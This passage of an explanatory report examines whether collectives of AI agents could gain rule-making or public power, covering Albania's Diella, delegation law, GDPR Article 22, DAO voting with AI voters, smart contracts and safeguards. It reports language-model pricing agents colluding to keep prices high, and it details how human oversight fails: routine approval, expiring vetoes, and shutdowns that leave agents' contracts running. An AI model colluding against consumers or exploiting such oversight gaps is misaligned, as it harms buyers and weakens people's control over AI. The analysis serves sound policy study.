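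Separate companies could make recovery even harder. If each owner had put their agent in its own LLC with €200 in the bank, the campsite could collect at most €20,000 from the companies, even if it won every case. It could still sue an owner who had personally been careless, because limited liability protects owners from the company's debts but not from responsibility for their own wrongs.

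## Whether a state can give public power to AI agents

AI agents that set cancellation fees for a group of bakeries can bind only the bakeries that accepted the arrangement. A town council, however, can fine a lorry driver from another country who never voted for its councillors or signed any agreement with it. If a state gave part of this public power to a group of AI agents, their decisions could bind everyone in its territory, which no contract could do.

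A state can give agents a larger or smaller part in its decisions. They may only write drafts, which an official studies and changes. They may in effect decide, if an official routinely approves whatever they produce. Or the law may let their decisions take effect without any official acting. An official signs the document after either careful review or routine approval, so the record may not show which one took place.

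Some states already let computers decide simple matters on their own. Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions if a legal rule authorises them and the authority has no discretion to exercise. A program could charge a fee from a fixed tariff under this provision, but it couldn't choose between two routes for a bypass, because that requires discretion, as does nearly every part of writing a new rule.

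### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known attempt to bring software into a government is Albania's Diella, which began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to the newspaper Dawn, he promised that it would take over all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts.

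The legal texts gave Diella much less authority than its ministerial title suggests. On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which appointed Rama prime minister. According to AI World, the decree's second article also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "Virtual Minister" called Diella. When asked that day whether this violated the constitution, Begaj did not describe the role as a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. A second decree three days later appointed the cabinet, but Diella was not on the list, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* shows that the government's website still called it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

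Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that it could not review the decrees in this kind of case because they addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule. It also found that the members had no standing to complain that the president had intruded on the powers of others. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

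The opposition lost, but the court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. It described Diella as a data-processing tool without legal personality, and held that using such a tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Responsibility for anything done through AI always stays with the body or official who legally holds the power, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). A company that lost a tender because of Diella's mistake would therefore presumably have to challenge the authority that ran the tender. Before the ruling, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had noted that the government had named nobody as legally responsible for the system. The court settled the principle of responsibility but did not specify which official would answer for a particular error.

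No report identifies a tender that Diella has decided. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence of a real decision-making role a month after the announcement. A year after the announcement, the head of the procurement agency still described the system as in development, according to ABC Color. Rama has since said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. By the government's count, Diella has had over 3 million interactions with users and helped to issue more than 160,000 documents with a digital seal, 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports. Issuing a copy of a record on request is useful, but it requires little judgement.

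In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which is to work with Diella on public procurement (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes plans to use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents, which is closer to drafting than to deciding, and reports that work on the new system is only beginning.

Diella is a single system that a government built and appointed. Even if it had decided tenders, it would have shown only what happens when people hand a task to software, not whether agents could form an institution and gain public power for it.

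### Delegating power to private bodies

American courts have long had to decide how far a legislature may let private parties make rules for others. A 1935 federal law let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry, including producers who had voted against them. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that the law gave power to private persons whose interests could conflict with those of the competitors they regulated, rather than to a presumably disinterested official.

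Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. By the same reasoning, AI agents could propose rules to an American agency if the agency kept the final decision.

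The courts give less weight to how often the agency uses that final say, so a power that officials seldom use can still count as a check. A private company forecasts the costs of a federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet access, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the forecasts to set what telephone companies must pay. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, its own rules treat the forecast as approved. A lower court thought this gave the company too much power, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advised and the commission kept the authority to decide.

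These cases may not apply to AI agents, which are not private persons. If a government ran the agents on its own computers, a court might treat them as equipment, like a calculator. But the concern in *Carter* was conflicting interests, and that concern applies to whoever controls the agents. For example, the company that hosts a language model may sell services to the authority that uses it, or compete with the firms the model would regulate.

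### Reasons, hearings and human review

An authority that decides about a particular person usually owes that person more than a correct procedure. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to hear people before taking an individual measure against them and to give reasons for their decisions. Agents can produce any number of reasons, but as with the votes in Rehm's fishery, a model's explanation of a choice may leave out what influenced that choice. If five agents vote 3–2 to refuse a permit, the three who voted to refuse may also have given different reasons. An official who signs the refusal would have to choose a reason and be able to defend it in court.

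General rules carry fewer procedural duties than decisions about individuals. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged for paving their street. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it required none when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Holmes explained that people affected by a general rule have to rely on their power, direct or remote, over those who make it. That power is mostly the vote. If elected councillors approved whatever AI agents produced without deciding for themselves, residents would lose the protection that is supposed to replace a hearing.

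Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A state can therefore permit such decisions by passing a law that includes those safeguards.

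An authority might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

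Suppose five agents vote on applications for housing benefit and an official signs the results. If the official nearly always follows the vote, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the vote is the decision and needs a law to authorise it. The boundary is uncertain because the judgment concerned private lenders and set no threshold percentage. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove heavy reliance, since a careful official would also often agree with good recommendations. An authority could test for reliance by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the official catches.

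Article 22 also has gaps. It protects human beings, so a construction company that loses a tender normally can't use it. And it covers decisions about individuals, so it barely addresses who may write a general rule.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting output automatically, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefit claims, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

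The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and helping judges interpret the law, but not awarding public contracts or drafting by-laws, so DW's statement that the Act classes systems like Diella as high-risk seems too broad. Albania is also not yet an EU member. Even where the Act's duty of human oversight applies, it requires that somebody be able to override the system, and that person may never do so.

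### From the agents' vote to a by-law

Suppose a town uses five AI agents to plan deliveries on its main street. The town has instructed each to represent one group: shops, residents, a school, the bus company and haulage firms. They vote 4–1 to ban lorries between 8 and 10 in the morning, with a fine of €80. At this point the ban is only a proposal, and a driver can ignore it. The details differ between countries, but to become a valid by-law it would typically have to pass through these steps:

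| Step | Who must act | What agents could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A statute gives the council power over street traffic | The legislature | Nothing, because the power must exist already |
| Somebody puts the ban on the agenda | A councillor or official | The text |
| The public can read the draft and object | The council | A summary of the objections |
| A majority adopts it at a valid meeting | The councillors | A recommendation |
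| A higher authority confirms it, in some countries | Usually a minister | A check for legal errors |
| The council publishes it with a starting date | The council | The notice |
| A driver receives a fine and can appeal | A traffic officer, then a court | Camera footage of the lorry |

The councillors' vote is the step most likely to become a formality. Agents can write proposals much faster than people can read them. If they sent the council 200 proposals in a month and the councillors had one two-hour meeting to consider them, each proposal would get 36 seconds. The councillors would have to rely on summaries, probably written by other agents, and they might stop reading the summaries after a few months without problems.

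The ban would probably still be valid. Courts generally check whether a council had the power to make a rule and followed the procedure, and rarely ask how long each member thought about it. But in *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English court quashed a refusal of permission for a gravel pit because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. His stated policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister did not object. A council that announced a policy of adopting whatever its agents voted for could lose on similar grounds. If it did the same without announcing it, and recorded a few plausible reasons each time, the practice would be much harder to detect.

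Albania may provide a test of whether AI agents can influence laws without holding public power themselves. In October 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced AI assistants for all 83 Socialist members of parliament, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025) reported. Members can read an assistant's summary and still make up their own minds. But if the assistants shared information and most members followed their advice when voting, the assistants could collectively influence laws.

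A legislature could also remove the need for councillors to vote, by passing a statute under which the agents' traffic rules take effect after 14 days unless the council objects. If the constitution allowed this, judges would have to treat the agents' vote as one of the criteria for a valid rule, under what Hart called the rule of recognition. The ban would then legally bind drivers who had never heard of the agents. In some countries, German-style limits on automated discretion would be an obstacle. The legislature could also repeal the statute at any time.

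A council that wants to keep its vote meaningful could limit how many agent proposals it considers at each meeting. It could also have councillors record a provisional view before they see the agents' recommendation, so that the record would show whether the recommendation changed their views.

### Speed and corruption

The main arguments for giving agents public power are that they work quickly and that nobody can bribe them. Rama has promoted a platform that uses AI to process start-ups' grant applications at any hour and lets applicants track their cases. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* argues that standardised procurement could leave officials less room to favour their friends. This is a serious argument in Albania, where companies have long suspected that the winner of a tender is known in advance.

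A state can get much of the gain in speed without giving AI agents any public power. Software can collect a bidder's tax certificates, check that the sums add up and flag two bids that share the same typing errors, while an official still chooses the winner. The remaining delay comes partly from notice periods, hearings and appeals, which exist to protect people.

The argument about corruption is stronger, but bribery can move to another step. Suppose a ministry wants 1,000 laptops, and a bribed official writes a specification that only one company's model meets. A system that cannot be bribed would then award the contract to that company every time. Someone who could edit the agents' instructions would have even more influence, since one short note swung most of the votes in Rehm's fishery.

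Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, which draws on reporting by the investigative network OCCRP. Courts have not tried the case, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case shows why the people who maintain such software need as much supervision as the officials it replaces, though it isn't evidence that anyone rigged Diella.

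Rama answers that losing bidders will be able to check the process page by page because it will be "manually auditable", according to remarks reported in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That would help, provided bidders can also see the instructions and the data, and someone with the power to reverse an award has to answer their complaints.

A government could also keep officials in charge but require a written explanation whenever they depart from the agents' recommendation. This would make it harder for a corrupt official to favour a friend. But an honest official would have to do extra work only when disagreeing, which would create an incentive to approve recommendations routinely. Requiring a short explanation whether officials agree or disagree would use up some of the time saved, but it would remove that incentive.

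## Control of money, code and computers

The bakeries' fee needs a court to enforce it, and the lorry ban needs councillors to adopt it. A collective that held its own money and controlled its own software might not need anyone's help, because a program could make a payment once the agents had voted for it.

### What agents need to act on their own

A collective needs five things to carry out decisions without asking a person each time, and someone outside it can usually take away each of them.

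| What the agents need | What they need it for | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Knowing what they decided and who has complied | Whoever runs the files or database |
| Stable identities | Counting votes and penalising the right agent | Whoever controls the agents' passwords or signing keys |
| Funds | Paying suppliers and members | A bank, the issuer of a digital currency, or people who must co-sign payments |
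| Computing power | Running at all | The owner who pays for it, the cloud company or the model's supplier |
| Permission to act on systems that people use | Booking, publishing or unlocking things | Whoever operates the system |

A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules, can make a collective of AI agents less dependent on others for its records, accounts and money. No single operator can delete the record, an account needs only a signing key, and a currency such as Ethereum's ether has no bank that could freeze it. But today's blockchains can't practically run large language models, so the agents still need a host. A ledger also can't unlock a door unless the door's owner has connected the lock to it.

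### How a vote becomes a payment

DAOs offer the most developed way to turn votes into payments. Whatever a DAO's legal form, a typical vote has four steps:

1. A member submits a proposal containing an exact instruction, such as "send 500,000 tokens from the treasury to this account".
2. Token holders vote, or let a delegate vote for them. The smart contract counts the tokens that each person held at a fixed moment, so nobody can vote, sell their tokens and let the buyer vote with them again.
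3. If the proposal passes, the contract holds it for a set period, often a few days.
4. After the delay, somebody triggers the instruction and the contract carries it out. It doesn't ask anyone whether the payment is still a good idea.

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, adds more steps. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO The Evolution of Decentralized Governance* describes at least seven days of discussion, a preliminary poll and then a binding vote on the ledger. The whole process takes about five weeks if nothing goes wrong.

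Some votes still depend on people to carry them out. In July 2026, the NEAR blockchain's governing body voted to stop giving developers 30% of the fees their programs generate. According to The Defiant's *NEAR Governance Votes to Scrap Developer Gas Rebate*, the change would take effect only with a new version of the network's software. Programmers therefore had to release that version, and the people running the network had to install it.

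Low turnout can give a small group of agents control over a DAO. Suppose a DAO has 100 million voting tokens, and a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum (minimum turnout) of 4 million. Holders of 6 million tokens vote. If agents holding 3.1 million tokens, or 3.1% of the total, vote yes and all the other voters vote no, the proposal passes with 51.7% of the votes cast.

Just over 200,000 more no votes would defeat this majority. The opponents could also have won by not voting, since the agents' 3.1 million votes alone would have missed the quorum. Some DAOs avoid this by counting only yes votes and abstentions towards the quorum. The agents would then need another 900,000 yes votes or abstentions.

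Voting power in real DAOs can be even more concentrated. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of over 370 proposals in Compound and Uniswap, two DAOs where as few as three to five voters could determine most outcomes. The paper also reports that no DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because an account on the ledger looks the same whether a person or a program controls it.

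AI agents could raise turnout in DAO votes because they can read every proposal with little effort. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) suggests that agents could vote on their users' behalf, even on a Sunday night, but warns that they might miss changes outside the DAO and that malicious actors could manipulate them.

Paying delegates to study proposals may not make them vote honestly. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. If payment depends only on voting weight, a delegate gains nothing by voting for the option they believe is right. Paying delegates only when they vote with a large winning majority can give them a reason to vote honestly, but it can also reward them for agreeing on something they don't believe. Copies of one language model might easily reach such agreement without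 studying the proposal.

### Arbitrum's voting agents

The best-documented use of AI voters began as an attempt to involve more people. In September 2024, Arbitrum's DAO lent the voting power of 7 million of its ARB tokens to a pool run by Event Horizon. People with few tokens could join for free and vote within the pool, which then cast all its votes the same way. A committee of human signers, the MSS, held the tokens and could veto the pool's vote.

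Event Horizon had few voters, with about 15 per proposal in October and 18 in December, according to its *Event Horizon Updates* (2024). In early 2025 it moved all voting to AI agents. A user answered a few questions in under two minutes, and an agent then read the proposals and voted according to the user's preferences. Event Horizon's *The mission* reports that the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks.

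Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than ten people voting by hand. The 90% was hypothetical, and the argument also depends on whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose 6,000 users favour a proposal and 4,000 oppose it. If 10% of the agents on each side vote the wrong way, the proposal still passes by 5,800 to 4,200. But if the agents share a model that misreads the proposal, all 1,000 errors could be votes against it by supporters' agents, which would produce a 5,000–5,000 tie.

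Users could override their agents by telling them how to vote, although one user wrote on the forum that this had failed every time they tried it. Event Horizon could freeze suspicious agents, and it promised the MSS 22 hours to use its veto after each pool vote closed.

Shortly before the change, somebody used fake identities to influence a vote in the pool. About 30 votes were cast, so 16 votes could have controlled all 7 million ARB. Event Horizon responded by monitoring internet addresses and blocking tools that hide them, but admitted it couldn't be certain that each agent represented a different person. SEEDGov, a delegate, later asked on the *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power* thread who controlled the pool's 187 agents, given that only 18 people had voted in December.

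Event Horizon also suggested that the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a close vote. But Arbitrum counts abstentions towards its quorum, so seven million abstentions could still have helped a proposal pass.

In May 2025 another delegate, L2BEAT, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, asked the DAO to reconsider the loan. L2BEAT supported experiments with AI agents but pointed out that the DAO had never approved this one. It offered three options: leave the pool's 7 million ARB alone, cut the amount to 100,000, or take it all back.

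The pool voted on its own future, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for keeping the full amount, three for losing everything and one abstention. These votes are weak evidence that AI agents will give up power willingly, because Event Horizon had already endorsed the cut and its agents took forum discussions into account. The wider DAO also chose the cut, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

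The agents could not resist, because they had never controlled the tokens. The pool did continue voting. Goverland (2025), an app that tracks DAO votes, shows 378 votes in the pool on an October proposal to change Arbitrum's quorum.

### Other AI voters

Polkadot, another blockchain, has a programme that gives selected delegates extra voting power. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim applied to run an AI system in the programme instead of using his own judgement. *Cybergov V0* reports that the system was accepted, but argues that current AI should not govern alone. The system uses three models to consider each proposal. All three abstained on *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, and one model's output gave the proposal's lack of detail as the reason. Karim can presumably stop the system, since he runs it.

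Such voters still seem rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 750 projects with usable descriptions and found ten that described agents taking part in governance, though this doesn't show that the agents ever voted.

*DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals, and its choices matched the final result about 93% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals passed. If about 93% passed, a program that always voted yes would score just as well. The agent also cast no live votes, so nobody had a reason to deceive it.

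*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a gradual move to a DAO without human review. In the final stage, AI agents representing different groups score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the DAO accepts the result. *QOC DAO* promises "unbiased governance", but somebody still has to choose the groups, criteria and weights. As in Rehm's fishery, whoever makes those choices could determine many results without voting.

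### How agents pay and identify themselves

Several recent standards would make it easier for a collective to use money. Under x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website answers an agent's request with a price. The agent resends the request with a signed payment attached, and the site delivers the purchase. The agent needs no account with the seller, and the standard does not require a person to approve each payment. Any such requirement has to come from the agent's wallet, the software that holds its signing key.

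Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, ties an agent's purchases more closely to the user. The user signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy, such as two concert tickets for no more than €100. In a dispute, the seller and the bank can check whether the agent stayed within the mandate.

A mandate to buy concert tickets does not commit the user to rules that agents make among themselves. In principle, though, one of the bakery owners could authorise her agent to pay any fee that the group adopts, up to €50. The agents' vote could then lead to a payment without her further approval, but only because she had agreed to this beforehand.

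A proposed Ethereum standard called ERC-8004 gives each agent an entry in a public registry, where others can leave ratings. The agent can keep this identity as it moves between services, which helps others recognise an agent they have dealt with before. But the registry doesn't show who is behind an agent, because an owner can transfer an entry to somebody else. It also doesn't show how many people are behind a group of agents, because one person can register many.

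### AgentCity's separation of powers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) combines voting, payments and identity in a design for agents with different owners. Agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. Every agent has a registered owner, who puts down a deposit and can lose it if the agent misbehaves.

A law about how to divide up a job would need at least five agents to sponsor it. After a debate, each agent ranks all the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% take part. The software compares every pair of options, and the option that wins the most comparisons becomes law. With options A, B and C, if most agents prefer A to B and most prefer A to C, A wins even if only a few rank it first.

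A program then checks the law against four requirements, including its budget, and an official agent called the Codifier turns the law into a smart contract by filling in a template. The agents in Rehm's fishery had more freedom here because they wrote their own code.

A human panel can freeze agents, change the constitution and punish owners. The agents cannot change the constitution or the voting procedure. In Ostrom's terms, they have power at the collective-choice level but not the constitutional level.

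Ruan and Zhang claim that if each agent is accountable to its owner, and most owners act in good faith, the group will behave as people want. This is the most doubtful part of the design. In the campsite example, every agent did what its owner wanted, but together the agents crashed the website. AgentCity would let the agents pass a law limiting requests, but they would have little reason to if the campsite had no vote and their owners faced no penalty.

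The design is also untested. When Ruan and Zhang published the paper in April 2026, they had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. They planned 40 runs with 200 agents each but had no results from them. Even the full experiment would replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, so it could not show whether real judges would be competent or honest. The design assumes that the Codifier and the other official agents are trustworthy. If the human panel and a majority of voting agents both turned against the system's purpose, the software would carry out their harmful laws.

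### Whether code can bind by itself

AgentCity treats smart contracts as "the law itself". A program can enforce a rule over money that people have placed under its control. It is less clear whether it can do so regardless of what people want, and two well-known cases support different conclusions.

In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether into a fund called The DAO, whose terms gave its code priority over any description of it. The program paid withdrawals before updating the account balance. That June, an attacker repeatedly requested payments before the balance updated, moving about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate account. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft because the code had allowed it.

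The Ethereum community did not accept that argument. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for about a month, which gave people time to respond. In July, developers released software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the people running the network installed the software. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

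The same code therefore produced two outcomes, depending on which ledger people chose to maintain. The attacker's coins on the old ledger were worth much less, because most people had moved to the new one. But the reversal took a month of public argument and cooperation across the network, which is unlikely for an ordinary loss, so a person who loses €400 to an agents' vote cannot in practice reverse the payment.

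*Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Its developers had already given up their ability to change or stop its main programs, so nobody could alter them, and they kept running despite the sanctions.

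Six users challenged the sanctions, and a federal appeals court agreed with them. The law let the government block foreign "property", which the court took to mean something a person can own and control. The court reasoned that nobody could control these programs or keep others from using them. It also rejected the argument that they were contracts, since a contract needs at least two parties. The court left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

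The ruling shows that software can keep running when neither its makers nor a government can switch it off, but it does not make the software's output legally binding. The court was deciding what the Treasury could sanction, and it limited its reasoning to programs that cannot be changed. Many DAOs can replace their contracts by voting, so the ruling might not protect them.

The law can also reach people involved with an unstoppable program. In August 2025, a jury convicted Tornado Cash's co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Money inside such a program can sometimes be frozen. After the 2022 sanctions, Circle, which issues USDC, froze the USDC held at Tornado Cash's addresses. The programs still worked, but they could not pay out those coins.

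Code can therefore bind people in practice once they have placed assets under its control. If an unalterable contract held Maria's €400, it could transfer the money after the agents' vote, even if the laboratory objected. But the contract could not make her deposit more, and a court could still order whoever received the money to repay her.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Wallet software can refuse any payment above a limit, which works well for a single agent but less well for a group. If 100 agents may each spend €50 a day, together they can spend €5,000 a day. A limit on the group's total would solve this, but somebody must know which agents belong to the group. Spending limits also don't prevent harm that costs no money, such as deleting files.

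Registration can help identify a group's members if the registry checks who owns each agent. Stricter checks make fake voters harder to create, but they also deter genuine voters. Event Horizon complained of this when it had to defend its pool. Even a careful registry can't detect an owner who lends their key to someone else.

A delay between the vote and its execution gives people time to notice a harmful decision. The delay saved The DAO's investors because many people were watching and had a way to act. In a smaller DAO, a few days might pass without anyone reading the proposal.

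A delay also offers little protection against a rule that does harm only after a later event, such as the deferred exile laws in Rehm's fishery. A two-day delay after the vote could end long before the crisis that triggers the exile, so the contract would need a second delay that starts when the condition is met.

A human veto can expire even if nobody has decided that it is no longer needed. ENS, a DAO that manages names on Ethereum, had a council that could veto harmful proposals. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, warned that the council's power would expire on 24 July 2026 and proposed renewing it for two years, but the proposal failed. *Kpk Delegate Communication Thread* records that Arbitrum delegates voted on abolishing the MSS in the same week that they cut Event Horizon's voting power. If a safeguard relies on such a committee, the committee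 needs a replacement before it closes.

Shutting down the agents is the most drastic safeguard, but a host may be slow to use it, as OpenAI was in July 2026. If the agents run on computers belonging to 50 companies, each company can stop only the agents on its own computers.

Shutting down the agents does not stop contracts they have already set up. Suppose they put €12,000 into a smart contract that pays a supplier €1,000 a month. If the host deletes every agent the next day, the contract can still pay the supplier for a year. The agents could have given a trusted person a key that pauses the payments, but that person could also stop legitimate payments or demand a bribe to let them continue.

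## How people come to follow rules that agents make

A smart contract can bind people who have put money under its control. A rule can also bind people who haven't deposited money or signed anything, if enough of the people they deal with already follow it.

Suppose 1,000 households and businesses in a town book repairs, haircuts and deliveries with one another by phone. Some of them start using AI agents, and the agents settle on their own rule that an offered time lapses after two minutes and anyone who misses it goes to the back of the queue. This rule could arise without a vote, as the names did in the naming game. It has no legal force, because no council adopted it and no owner agreed to it. But a plumber whose agent fills his diary has little reason to answer the phone, which gives customers who know this less reason to call him.

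### When leaving alone costs too much

Let $x$ be the share of the town's users who follow the agents' standard. A booking system is more useful the more people it reaches, so suppose the agents' standard is worth $10x$ euros a month to each follower, and the phone is worth $12(1-x)$ to each person who still uses it. The two are equal when

$$10x = 12(1-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \tfrac{12}{22} \approx 0.545$$

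| Share following the agents' standard | Worth to each follower | Worth to each phone user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | €12.00 |
| 0.5 | €5.00 | €6.00 |
| 0.6 | €6.00 | €4.80 |
| 0.9 | €9.00 | €1.20 |
| 1 | €10.00 | – |

The phone is the better system if everyone uses it. But once more than about 545 people follow the agents' standard, each remaining phone user gains by switching to it. Below that number, each follower gains by going back to the phone. The town therefore moves toward everyone using one system or the other, depending on how many people follow the standard at the start.

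When 90% of the 1,000 people book through agents, a follower who goes back to the phone alone gets €1.20 a month instead of €9. If all 1,000 went back together, each would get €12. The person who goes back alone loses €7.80 without anyone punishing them, because most other people have stopped answering the phone. Not answering makes sense for each of them as long as they expect everyone else to keep booking through agents. In practice, the rule therefore binds at least the people to whom €7.80 a month matters.

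The agents' standard could not reach this point one user at a time, because the first follower would give up €12 for almost nothing. But suppose one company supplies booking software to 600 of the users and makes the agents' standard the default in an update. The share of users following it jumps to 0.6, and the remaining 400 now have a reason to follow it too. Much of the power here belongs to the company that sets the default. High adoption is also poor evidence that people prefer a standard, since everyone in this example ends up with €10 instead of €12.

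The model assumes that people must choose one system. If the plumber could keep a phone line alongside his agent for €1 a month, then at a share of 0.9 he would get €9.20 from using both, slightly more than from the agent alone. Such a rule binds people less strongly when they can cheaply keep using the alternative.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The nearest evidence comes from markets, where programs already set many prices. In an early experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it. In places with two competing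 stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to use the software.

Pricing programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two hotels compete for 100 guests a night, and each room costs €60 to provide. If both charge €100, each fills 50 rooms and earns €2,000. If one cuts its price to €90 and attracts 80 guests, it earns €2,400 that night. But if the other matches the cut the next day, each earns only €1,500. Over the two nights, the hotel that cut its price earns €100 less than if it had kept charging €100, so a program that has learned to expect a matching cut will not lower its price.

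Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether many firms would use them. Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in charge of competing firms. Each agent saw all past prices and the demand for its own product. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest cooperating with the competitor or mention that the competitor was a program.

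The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions changed how high prices went. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered most, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A 2026 revision found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

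Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. Prices then rose substantially, so the worry about price wars helped cause the high prices.

In a related experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Both experiments used small, simulated markets. Real sellers face new competitors and customer complaints, which might make high prices harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. That is consistent with the experiments, but a firm can also raise its markup by learning more about its own customers, without affecting how its rivals behave.

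### From a high price to a rule for sellers

When hotels' pricing programs charge €100 instead of €90, a guest who pays the higher price has suffered an outside effect. The programs' pattern of pricing is a practice among sellers, and she isn't one of the people expected to follow it. No rule requires her to book a room, and she breaks none by sleeping at a friend's house. This remains true even if every hotel in town charges the same and she has no good alternative.

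The hotel's own staff may be bound by a suggested price. It becomes a rule for them when departing from it has bad consequences, such as a price war or trouble with the people who monitor their decisions. American courts have begun to examine what such pressure might look like.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only if competitors have agreed with each other, so charging similar prices is not enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests accused casino hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room rates through a shared program called Rainmaker. They alleged that the hotels gave the program confidential prices and occupancy figures, which it pooled to recommend rates. According to the complaint, the program's supplier said that clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. In July 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third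 Circuit, allowed the case to proceed.

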